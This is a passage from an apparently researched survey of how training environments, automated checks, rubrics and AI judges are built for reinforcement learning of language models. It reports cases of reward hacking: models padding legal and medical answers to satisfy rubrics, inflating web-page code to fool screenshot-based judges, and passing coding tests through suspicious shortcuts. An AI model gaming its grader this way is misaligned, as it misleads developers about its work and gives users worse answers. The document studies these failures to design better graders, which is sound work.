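Employees at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, even though the company promotes rest. WOWO reports a concern that AI could pick up such norms. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so a model that reads about overwork during training doesn't necessarily learn to approve of it. But a grader can reward overwork without anyone intending it.

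Suppose a task asks for a product-launch schedule, and the grader checks only that every job has an owner and finishes by Friday. The grader would pass a plan that gives night shifts to an employee who has complained of exhaustion, but fail one that delays the launch by two days. After many such tasks, the model may learn to disregard the strain its plans put on staff. Adding a limit on employees' working hours to the grader's checks would discourage this. Imitation could pass on habits more directly, since a model trained to reproduce a manager's midnight demands would learn to write similar messages.

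WOWO reports no test of whether models have picked up unhealthy norms in this way. Mehta and colleagues observed more useful habits after CoreCraft training. The model checked dates explicitly, confirmed that parts were compatible before adding up prices, and wrote customer emails with the order number, expected delivery date and next steps.

### Buggy copies and real software

*SoftwareGym* partly supports the lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy websites. An AI agent tested the invented applications with a mouse and keyboard, and the first versions passed only 54.9% of the tests on average. Two rounds of repair raised this to 91.5%. In a separate comparison that started at 50.4%, repairs based only on reading the code lowered the pass rate slightly to 48.8%, while repairs that used the results of these tests raised it to 83.1%.

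A copy can work well and still differ from the real product. Suppose the real customer database saves an edit only when the user clicks "Save", but the copy saves every edit automatically. A model trained on the copy could learn to skip the click. It would pass every database check in training and then lose Priya's correction in the real product. Li and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real product.

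One response is to spend more on the copy, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a complex product. Suppliers also pay for knowledge of real workplaces. Stanciuc reports that Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs, and that micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. Real records can make the tasks more realistic, but they don't correct errors in how the copied software behaves.

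Another response is to put the real software in a container. Bechard and colleagues did this with ServiceNow, ERPNext and GitLab, a platform for managing code. They gave each system its own isolated data and checked the results by querying the running software. Using the real software largely removes the differences in behaviour, but each program takes work to set up, and many office products run only on their owners' servers. Jin and colleagues warn that a model trained on a few real programs may learn habits that suit only those programs. In their test on 120 tasks in invented applications, the model trained on real programs solved 33.3%, the one trained on invented programs solved 40.0%, and the one trained on both solved 47.5%.

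Software owners can make this easier by supplying the real code. ServiceNow and Salesforce have published environments for testing agents on business tasks. But some companies don't want AI agents using their products. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. A developer who wants a model to practise shopping there would probably have to build a copy.

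## Environments written by language models, and whether more of them helps

A language model can write a simple messaging app for training, with its own rules and tools, for about a dollar, whereas a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that has produced 191 such environments, with about 7,000 tasks. At the prices it reports, the whole collection would cost roughly $700 in model fees. A developer can therefore have almost as many environments as it wants, but it still has to find out whether they work properly and whether training in more of them makes a model better at anything else.

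### From a theme to a working environment

EnvScaler takes its themes from existing collections of requests to AI assistants. A language model keeps the requests that depend on stored records, such as cancelling an order, and works out what kind of software each one needs. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates. One of the resulting themes is a mobile messaging app, which the pipeline builds like this:

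1. A language model plans what the app stores (users, contacts, messages and conversations), its rules (only registered users can send messages) and its tools, such as one for deleting a message.
2. The language model writes the plan as a Python program, in which each tool is a function that reads or changes the stored data.
3. Two AI agents test the program, and the pipeline discards it if the tools misbehave too often.
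4. A language model fills the app with invented data: five users, with their contacts and past messages.
5. It writes a task to suit this data. Because the data comes first, the task is less likely to involve a message that nobody sent.
6. It splits the task into a checklist and writes a short function to check each item against the final data. The reward is the share of these functions that pass.

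The average environment has about 19 tools, and in a trial of 50 tasks a typical attempt took around 15 steps.

In step 3, one agent calls the tools without seeing their code, sometimes with deliberately bad input, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other agent reads the code, the tool's output and any changes to the data, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. After 100 calls, the pipeline discards any environment that scores below 85%. This removed 75 of the 266 environments it had built. The most common faults were basic coding errors, such as using the wrong type of data. Testing accounts for about three-quarters of an environment's cost.

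These agents evaluate one tool call at a time, before any task exists. They can't detect that a later task needs something the tools don't allow, or that a checking function checks the wrong place for the answer.

### A check that no attempt can pass

The messaging app itself contains both faults. In Song and colleagues' example task, a user named Brandon has failed to reach Gabby about a meeting. The model has to add Gabby to Brandon's contacts, send a corrected invitation, archive their existing conversation, delete the failed message and tell a colleague. Nine functions check the result.

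One function checks for an "archived" mark on the conversation's record, but the archiving tool never sets it because it keeps a separate list of archived conversations. The check fails whatever the model does, so the highest possible reward is 8/9. Another function checks that Gabby's phone number appears in the contacts. A different user already has Gabby as a contact, so this check passes before the model does anything.

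The printed attempt, by a Qwen model, also shows how a wrong action can go unnoticed. None of the tools returns the existing conversation's ID, so the model created a second conversation and archived that one. No function checks for extra conversations. The attempt scores 8/9, the same as if the model had archived the right conversation or none.

GRPO would limit the damage. A check that always fails lowers the score of every attempt at the task equally, so subtracting the group's average cancels the effect, and the model learns nothing about archiving. EnvScaler's own training uses a related method, Reinforce++, which normalises advantages across different tasks, so a fault like this could also make good work look worse than it was. One example isn't enough to tell how common such faults are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the 191 environments above 8.5 on average for correctness and robustness,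 but it was rating the programs, not how well the tasks and checks fit them, which is where these faults lie.

### Programmed worlds and improvised ones

A developer can also build an environment without a program. A second language model, the simulator, receives each action and writes what the software would have returned. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both approaches, covers a project called Simia that generated more than 90,000 steps of artificial experience from a handful of example attempts, without access to any real software. A developer can start using a simulator almost immediately, and it can cover software that would be hard to program.

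A simulator's weakness is consistency. If the model in training deletes a message, a program removes the record and the message stays deleted. A simulator has to keep track of the deletion, and may list the message again ten steps later. The survey cites a study in which simulators trained on tens of thousands of recorded attempts predicted the next state of two structured text worlds with about 99% accuracy. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, about 14% of 15-step attempts and 22% of 25-step attempts would contain at least one false reply. Programs have bugs too, but a bug usually produces the same result each time, so a developer can find and fix it, though a model in training can exploit it just as reliably until then.

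Programs also need much less compute than language-model simulators. EnvScaler's reinforcement learning uses 512 attempts per step for up to 200 steps. At 15 actions per attempt, a simulator would have to generate up to about 1.5 million replies, each of which a program could produce with almost no compute.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, chose programs for both reasons. Their pipeline wrote 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, at about 57 cents per environment including its tasks. Unlike EnvScaler's pipeline, it writes the tasks first, then a database and tools that make them possible. If code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error to the language model, which tries again up to five times.

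To save money, the team tolerated errors in up to 10% of the results at each stage, so it lets an AI judge decide the final grade. Code compares the database before and after the attempt, and the judge uses that comparison along with the full record of what the model did. The judge can return "environment error" when the software was at fault. This can keep good work from failing because of a bug, but an AI judge costs money and makes mistakes.

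Some evidence suggests that graders do better when they rely on code. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write logic puzzles and compared three ways of grading answers in the same kind of training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the trained model scored 75.2% when programs had checked its answers, 74.9% when programs had computed the reference answers, and 68.8% when Claude had worked out the reference answers by reasoning alone. On a harder version of the benchmark, the three methods produced about equal scores.

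The two approaches can be combined. EnvScaler keeps its software in code but uses a language model to play the user in conversational tasks, because people's replies are difficult to program. *Agent-World* (2026), which is separate from Agent World Model, addresses the problem of invented data by sending an agent to collect real structured data from the web for its databases. It then builds and tests tools around them.

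### What a passing reference solution proves

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test before accepting a generated task. Each command-line task consists of an instruction, input files, a reference solution, tests and a container to run them in. Because changing one part can break the others, the language model rewrites all five together. The pipeline then runs the reference solution and accepts the task only if the solution earns the full reward. It generated 203 candidate tasks to get 100 accepted ones.

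This test would have caught the archiving fault in the messaging app, because no solution could have scored more than 8/9. It would have missed the faulty check on Gabby's phone number, which every attempt passes. To catch that, a developer also has to run the checks on the untouched starting state, much as Qwen's repository pipeline runs its tests on the broken code.

Wu and colleagues say that the full reward certifies "internal task consistency". A task can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose an instruction asks for the price before tax of an item that costs $120 with 20% tax included. The right answer is $100, because $100 plus 20% is $120. If the language model that writes the task takes 20% off $120, its reference solution will give $96 and its tests will require $96. The task passes the consistency check, and training on it penalises the right answer.

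Tasks from real repositories are less exposed to this because the bug report, the fix and the tests come from people working on an actual program, and often from more than one of them. In a generated task, one misunderstanding can spread to every part. For both kinds of task, one passing solution doesn't show whether the tests would accept other correct solutions or reject shortcuts.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these problems in *RLVE* when they asked leading models to write reasoning environments. The instructions were sometimes ambiguous, the programs that generated problems were unreliable, and the checkers could not handle the variety of answers models gave. The team built 400 environments by hand instead. Language models have improved since then, but better code does not by itself give a task an independent way to establish the correct answer.

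### Training the writer and the solver together

Most pipelines produce a fixed collection, which becomes less useful as the model masters it. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the environment writer as well. A single language model has two roles. As the designer, it writes an environment in Python, either a game or a set of simulated tools, along with a hint that suggests a strategy without giving the exact answer. As the solver, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The solver's reward comes from the environment, and the designer's depends on how much the hint helped:

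gap = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

The gap is close to zero if the solver succeeds without the hint, because the environment is too easy, or if it fails even with the hint, in which case the environment may be impossible. The gap is large when the solver could do the task but hasn't yet learned how. In one of the printed games, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, a gap of 0.35.

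A large gap could also mean that the designer left something essential out of the game and put it in the hint. In another printed game, the average rose from 0.00 to 1.00 with the hint, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint gave away most of the method. The full reward formula offers some protection against this, because the gap counts for only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint, so an environment that nobody can solve without the hint earns little of it.

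On its own, the designer repeats its ideas. In one run it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. SPADE therefore gives it new documents for each round of design, such as mathematics pages and science textbooks for games, or code for simulated tools. SPADE also keeps a record of earlier environments with large gaps, and the designer can write variations of them.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on games and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles:

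| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the record of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed collection written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE's 400 handmade environments | 53.0 |
| Designer not trained, and no record | 40.5 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training left the model worse than before, even though that version still had the documents and its environments were as varied as the full system's. Variety is evidently not enough if the environments are otherwise poor or badly matched to the solver. The experiment removed two parts at once, so it doesn't show which removal caused the decline. For the SPADE variants and the GPT-5.5 collection, the researchers also picked the best point in each run by its average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores somewhat.

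### More environments or more problems

Many of these environments can generate unlimited problems, so a developer can add problems without adding variety. A fair test of whether variety helps has to separate its effect from the effect of having more problems.

RLVE does this with 400 reasoning environments, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. In the sorting environment, a program generates a random list, the model sorts it without running any code, and the program checks the result. Harder levels use longer lists. Each environment starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts at the current top level right. Later, the easiest levels drop out. After 400 training steps, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12, so environments need different difficulty settings. Training with the same fixed difficulty range for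 all environments gave worse results.

Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the environments and tested them on 50 others. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and the training was otherwise identical. All four models did better on the test environments as the number of training environments rose. A single environment could supply unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that breadth itself helps, although people rather than language models wrote the environments, and the test problems came from the same collection.

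RESYN tested the same idea with environments that a language model had written. From about 100 keywords, Claude wrote eight environments each, and 418 survived the filters. One filter kept only environments where Claude's own success rate fell as the difficulty setting rose. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 problems, spread over different numbers of environments:

| Environments | Problems from each | BIG-Bench Hard |
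|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 65.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |

The model trained on the largest set did best, but the one trained on 100 environments did slightly worse than the one trained on 25. The researchers drew each set at random and report only one model per set, so some of the differences may be due to which environments were drawn.

The choice of benchmark also favours the largest set. He and colleagues got some of the keywords by showing a language model one problem from every part of BIG-Bench Hard, so a set of 400 environments is likely to cover more of the benchmark's subjects than a set of 25. The model may have improved because it had practised more of the tested subjects. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that breadth produces a general skill.

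In another SPADE comparison, games covering six kinds of reasoning, such as spatial reasoning and causal inference, raised the average score to 58.3, compared with 53.7 for games covering two. EnvScaler reports that scores kept rising as the number of environments grew, and that the first 20 brought the largest improvement. That experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and the sets with fewer environments probably also had fewer examples.

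A small set of tasks can improve a model a lot if the tasks suit it. Envs-FORGE first measures how often the model solves an existing task, then makes the task harder, easier or just different, aiming for a pass rate of about 50%. Training on only 100 of these tasks raised Qwen 3.5 35B's score on one set of command-line tests from 40.0% to 49.2%. With 100 tasks written by simpler methods, it scored between 43.2% and 46.8%, so much of the gain didn't depend on choosing the difficulty this way.

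### Similar tests and different work

The table separates tests that resemble the training from more distant ones, because a model that gets better at unfamiliar puzzles may not have improved at science or office work. All figures are gains in percentage points over the untrained model, and those for SPADE and RLVE are averages over several tests.

| Training | Base model | Similar tests | More distant tests |
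|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | Qwen3-8B | Tool use: +13.0, +12.5, +6.6 | None reported |
| Envs-FORGE | Qwen 3.5 35B | Command line: +9.2, +6.4 | Repository repair: +3.7 |
| RESYN | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BIG-Bench Hard: +9.3 | School mathematics: +9.1; competition mathematics: +4.2 |
| RLVE | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | – | Mathematics, code and logic: +3.4 |
| SPADE (games) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Puzzles: +13.2 | Mathematics, science and code: +2.9 |
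| RLVE, rerun by SPADE's team | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Puzzles: +8.0 | Mathematics, science and code: −2.4 |

RLVE's original result is good evidence of transfer. Its base model had already trained for more than 20,000 hours of chip time on a large collection of problems and had stopped improving. Another 3,600 hours on that collection added only 0.5 points, while 1,100 hours on RLVE's environments added 3.4. But when SPADE used the same environments to train a much larger model, its puzzle scores rose and its scores in mathematics, science and code fell. Smaller Qwen3 models in the same experiment improved on everything. The larger model was already much better at mathematics and science than the smallest one, so it may have learned less from sorting lists and similar exercises.

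RESYN's gains in mathematics are harder to interpret because they might come from better reasoning or from a better approach to answering questions without examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, the untrained model improved from 65.9% to 70.4% when its prompt included three worked examples. The trained model scored 73.2% with the same number of examples, so its lead shrank from 9.3 points without examples to 2.8 with them. A few examples could evidently provide some of the same benefit as training.

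The tool-use results show transfer to unfamiliar software but not to a different kind of work. EnvScaler's tests cover systems such as vehicle controls, airline bookings and food delivery, but in each the model still has to choose tools, fill in their inputs and keep track of records. In an imitation experiment, training on the half of the environments most similar to one benchmark worked about as well as training on the least similar half, which suggests that the model learned general habits of using tools. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments are also meant to produce this kind of transfer. Liu and colleagues list final scores of 45.0 and 51.9 for its 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark, but they don't list starting scores, so it is unclear how much the training added.

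Transfer can be uneven even within one benchmark. One part of EnvScaler's main test leaves out information that the model has to request from the user. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate attempts without a user raised its score on that part only from 22.0 to 23.5, while training it to imitate conversations raised the score to 30.5. Another part withholds a necessary tool, which EnvScaler's training examples never did, and imitation brought no improvement there. Training with SPADE's simulated tools produced a similar pattern across benchmarks. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most like its training tasks and 3.6 on the least similar one.

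The Qwen team found that skills Qwen3-Coder-Next had learned in one coding harness carried over only weakly to others, although the programming itself was the same. This fits the doubts about transfer that Scale AI's product head and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees expressed. Most of the results above suggest that skills transfer, but that the gains usually shrink as the work becomes less familiar.

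Training a model on the particular job a developer has in mind can still be the better choice. Song and colleagues compared EnvScaler's examples with APIGen-MT, a dataset that covers only two environments, both identical to those in a customer-service benchmark. Training a small Qwen model to imitate APIGen-MT raised its score on that benchmark by 13.8 points, but changed its scores on two other tool-use tests by −3.9 and +1.9. EnvScaler's examples raised those two scores by about 11 points each and lowered the customer-service score by 1.6. The datasets also differ in size and style, so breadth is not the only possible cause. Still, a company that wants a model to handle airline bookings has a reason to pay for an airline-booking environment, even when hundreds of others cost almost nothing.

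## Work without one right answer: rubrics and AI judges

No test can check whether a slide deck makes a convincing case or a legal memo gives sound advice, so an AI judge usually scores such work against a rubric. A model in training can then exploit gaps in the rubric as well as the judge's mistakes.

### How a padded memo wins

Suppose a bakery wants to leave its ten-year lease early. The lease allows this after year five if the bakery gives written notice by March 31 and owes no rent on the day it leaves. The bakery is now a month behind on rent. A lawyer asks the model for a memo on what the bakery should do, and the grader scores the memo on six weighted criteria. The last is a pitfall, a mistake the memo has to avoid.

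| Criterion | Weight | One-page memo | Six-page memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the bakery must give written notice by March 31 | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says it must pay the overdue rent | 4 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to deliver the notice | 2 | Met | Met |
| Discusses subletting | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses negotiating with the landlord | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Pitfall: guarantees that the landlord won't object | 3 | Avoided | Avoided |
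| **Reward** | 18 | 14/18 = 0.78 | 18/18 = 1.00 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met and pitfalls avoided, divided by the total weight.

The one-page memo tells the client what to do. The six-page memo buries the same recommendation among alternatives. On page five, it also says the bakery can stop paying rent once it has given notice. If the bakery did that, it could lose its right to leave, but no criterion covers this mistake. If GRPO compared only these two attempts, the long memo would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, so training would reinforce both the padding and the bad advice.

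The lawyer could add a pitfall about withholding rent, or a limit on length, but listing what a memo should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

Language models write many rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of this kind of training, OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

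### Qwen's judge that uses the web page

A web page can load without errors and still look ugly or have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen team's first judge for web design, described in *The Verification Horizon*, used a page's source code and screenshots to score it against a checklist averaging 26 items. More than a third of the items concerned whether features worked, and the rest covered things such as content, layout and appearance.

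In a trial with 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons, although ties may account for some of the disagreement. These comparisons matter more for training than the overall ranking, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

Models trained against judges that saw only a web page's code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, the code that makes a page respond to the user. This raised their scores without improving the pages. The judges couldn't detect the problem from screenshots, which don't show what happens when someone fills in a form or opens a menu.

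The replacement interacts with the page. A planning model reads a description of the page and the checklist, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens. A judge then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. Because the planner writes the whole list in advance, it can't respond to an unexpected pop-up. The Qwen team considered an agent that chose each click as it went, but found it too resource-intensive and too likely to compound its errors.

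When the new judge provided the reward for reinforcement learning, the model reached higher test scores than with two judges that didn't use the page, and the length of its code stayed stable. The report shows this comparison only as training curves. It gives exact figures for a different use, in which the judge helped choose the best of four pages for a Qwen model to imitate. That model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on Qwen's automated web-design benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545.

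The human scores are the better evidence because the judge had no part in them. The 36-point gain in the automated rating is only a little larger than the noise, since the rating moved by up to 30 points when the team repeated parts of that evaluation for the same model. Both gains compare the model with its version before this extra training. The team didn't train another copy on pages chosen by the old judge, so the figures don't show how much the browser contributed.

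### Choosing training data with a codebase inspector

The Qwen team also tested whether its AI evaluator for long programming projects could select training data. A strong in-house model wrote 19,050 projects and also served as the evaluator. The team kept the projects that scored at least 8, about half of them. It then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, to imitate different selections of the projects.

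| Projects used for training | Number | Score at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All projects | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With the same number of projects, the evaluator's selection beat a random one by 1.91 points. Training a model on all the projects worked better still, but took 600 steps instead of 426. That model's score also went from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75 between checkpoints, so a two-point difference could be partly luck. The evaluator seems most useful when a developer can't train on all its data.

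Filtering is also easier than providing a reward. A filter can throw away good projects as long as it keeps few bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator has to rank attempts correctly and give them clearly different scores. The best evaluator the team tried, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the strongest of up to four projects 70.4% of the time. Adding more rules to the evaluator's instructions didn't always help. The most detailed version lowered a Qwen model's success rate at picking the strongest project by nearly eight points.

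### Rubrics from doctors and business experts

Doctors can help write the rubrics for training runs that have too many attempts for them to score themselves. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 health questions, each with a pair of answers from AI models. Three doctors independently chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric consistent with the majority's choice, one doctor suggested corrections, and another checked them. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of review.

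The work involved 111 doctors and cost $15,173, or about $2 per question. It took 632 hours, or less than five and a half minutes per question for three votes and at least two reviews, so many of the checks must have been brief.

Training on these examples raised a small Qwen model's score from 5.2% to 22.9% on HealthBench Hard, the difficult subset of an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Lyu and colleagues had also trained the same model to imitate good answers to some HealthBench questions. Its scores rose on those questions but showed no lasting improvement on others. To extend the doctors' work, the team condensed the rubrics into 119 principles, such as stating clearly what a doctor can't determine without an examination. A language model used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions.

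*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports the separate effects of several training stages on a medical model. Imitation added 7.6 points on HealthBench Hard, reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics added 12.5, and a further stage with rubrics updated during training added 3.1. After 200 steps, the model reached 56.2 when the judge scored each criterion separately, compared with 50.5 when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. None of these figures is corrected for answer length.

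*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 training tasks for business work that experts wrote for Surge AI. Business writing makes up 39% of them and scheduling 22%. Each task has 10 to 40 criteria. Before writing the criteria, the expert restates what the user really wants. For example, a user might ask for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish economics article. A rubric based on the literal request might give credit for a list of beginner's vocabulary, which would be too basic for this user.

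The author also tests each criterion on the judge by grading a sample answer by hand and checking that the judge agrees. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge objected to "his heart", so the author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted.

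Surge trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 of these tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a Qwen model roughly 60 times larger that hadn't been trained on the tasks. Its scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two benchmarks from other developers, which makes it less likely that it had only learned Surge's style of rubric. The results come from a single training run by a company that sells this kind of data.

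### How well judges agree with experts

On ordinary answers, good AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, measures this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and 0.59 among the experts themselves. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, a Qwen judge agreed with lawyers on 79% of criteria. But *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that while strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers, weaker open models did not.

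How often AI judges agree with experts also depends on the question. When the two compared research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan. A rubric therefore works best when its criteria are specific rather than matters of taste.

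Experts disagree with each other. The three doctors in *ClinAlign* chose the same answer for only 55.2% of the questions (kappa = 0.47), so a judge that perfectly reproduced one doctor's preferences would often disagree with another's.

### How models game a rubric

These comparisons used answers from models that hadn't been trained to score well with the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied the effects of such training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics. One AI judge set the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

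With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

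The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A judge might give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that advised giving the landlord notice but didn't mention March 31. It might assume something that wasn't in the answer, or accept a related point in place of the required one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can keep giving credit even after the required information is deleted from an answer. Correcting one such mistake can change an attempt's GRPO advantage from positive to negative.

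A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and about one point lower for both accuracy and relevance.

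The bakery memo shows how this can happen. In the team's sample of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. During training, the model satisfied more of the first kind of criterion and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation. Also, no doctors compared the answers, so the AI panel may have judged long ones too harshly.

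Rubrics written by physicians have a milder version of the same imbalance. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something, and the panel's verdicts again differed with and without the rubrics. The medical gains above are harder to interpret as a result, because a model can score higher on HealthBench by covering more points even if a doctor would prefer a shorter and more accurate answer. Surge's researchers checked for this kind of problem by reading some answers from before and after training. They found no general decline in quality, but a blind comparison would have been a stronger test.

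Most proposed remedies make the judge harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges. A simple average did no better than the best judge alone, but giving confident judges more weight and skipping attempts on which the judges disagreed did better than any judge alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge known biases so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them.

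These methods can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training. *KMed-31B* updates its rubrics, which can then account for habits that appear later.

### Cheap, faithful and robust

*The Verification Horizon* argues that a grader should be practical to run at the scale of training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard for a model to exploit, but that most existing graders meet only two of these demands. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what users want. AI judges are also practical to run and more faithful to what users want, but they are easy to exploit. Human experts meet the last two demands but are too expensive to use throughout training.

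The evidence supports the claim about cost. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge graded all 12,800 attempts in a small training run for about $12. The run had 50 steps, each with eight attempts at 32 tasks. *LexRubric* paid about $1.50 for each expert to grade one task. At that rate, having one expert grade each attempt would cost $19,200 for the *Autorubric* run and more than $37,000 for the 25,000 attempts in one step of Xiaomi's run. Training would also have to wait for the experts to finish.

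The other two demands are less clear-cut. Tests can be far from robust when the model can access the answer. Qwen found that more than a quarter of its own model's attempts passed with the help of suspicious shortcuts. AI judges are faithful on ordinary answers, but the medical experiment shows that an incomplete rubric can lead even a strong judge to prefer worse answers.

Human judges can be fooled too. The Qwen team found that human reviewers tended to favour web pages that looked impressive but didn't work, and that a rubric reduced this tendency. It is also hard to know how easily a model trained for thousands of steps to please experts could fool them, since almost nobody can afford to try.

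The claim therefore usefully describes what each grader does badly, but a combination can do better than any one of them. Experts can write or correct a rubric once, and an AI judge can apply it to thousands of attempts. Tests can check the parts of the work that have definite answers. A combined grader can meet all three demands well enough for a model to improve, though it meets none of them perfectly.

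### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

If tests provide a more reliable reward than rubrics, models should improve faster at work that tests can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this is happening, with "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a test in which frontier agents did open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers, although AI has improved rapidly at research tasks with checkable results.

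The rejected papers show that a gap exists in AI research, but finding out whether it is growing would require measuring both kinds of work repeatedly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

Some evidence from other fields points the other way. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded spreadsheet models of Cisco's purchase of the software company Splunk. A human professional's work scored 77.5% and took 20 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9% in about 38 minutes. This is only one task, but it is the kind of professional work that tests can't fully grade. On Surge's public benchmark of 75 expert-written tasks, GPT-5.4 met every criterion on 4.9% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 38.7%. Progress on this benchmark has been uneven, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.3 points more than Opus 4.7.

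Rubric scores could be misleading, because a model can get better at meeting criteria without producing better work. Surge's tasks are also single requests with many specific requirements, so they are closer to checkable work than a research project is. The best measure would be to have experts compare finished work without knowing who or what produced it.

An imprecise grader can still be useful for training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to score coding attempts before they were finished. When two attempts differed, the rubric and the final tests agreed on which was better only about 60% to 65% of the time. Yet a model trained on the rubric scores solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. However, the researchers built the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, which a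 developer can't do for legal memos.

Better judges may narrow the gap. In Scale AI's medical experiment, training with the weaker judge lowered the overall quality of answers by 2.26 points on the panel's seven-point scale, while training with the stronger one lowered it by 0.95. In science, the decline shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it still preferred the original model in all four cases, so rubrics will also need to penalise more of what can go wrong.

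## Users' reactions as the reward
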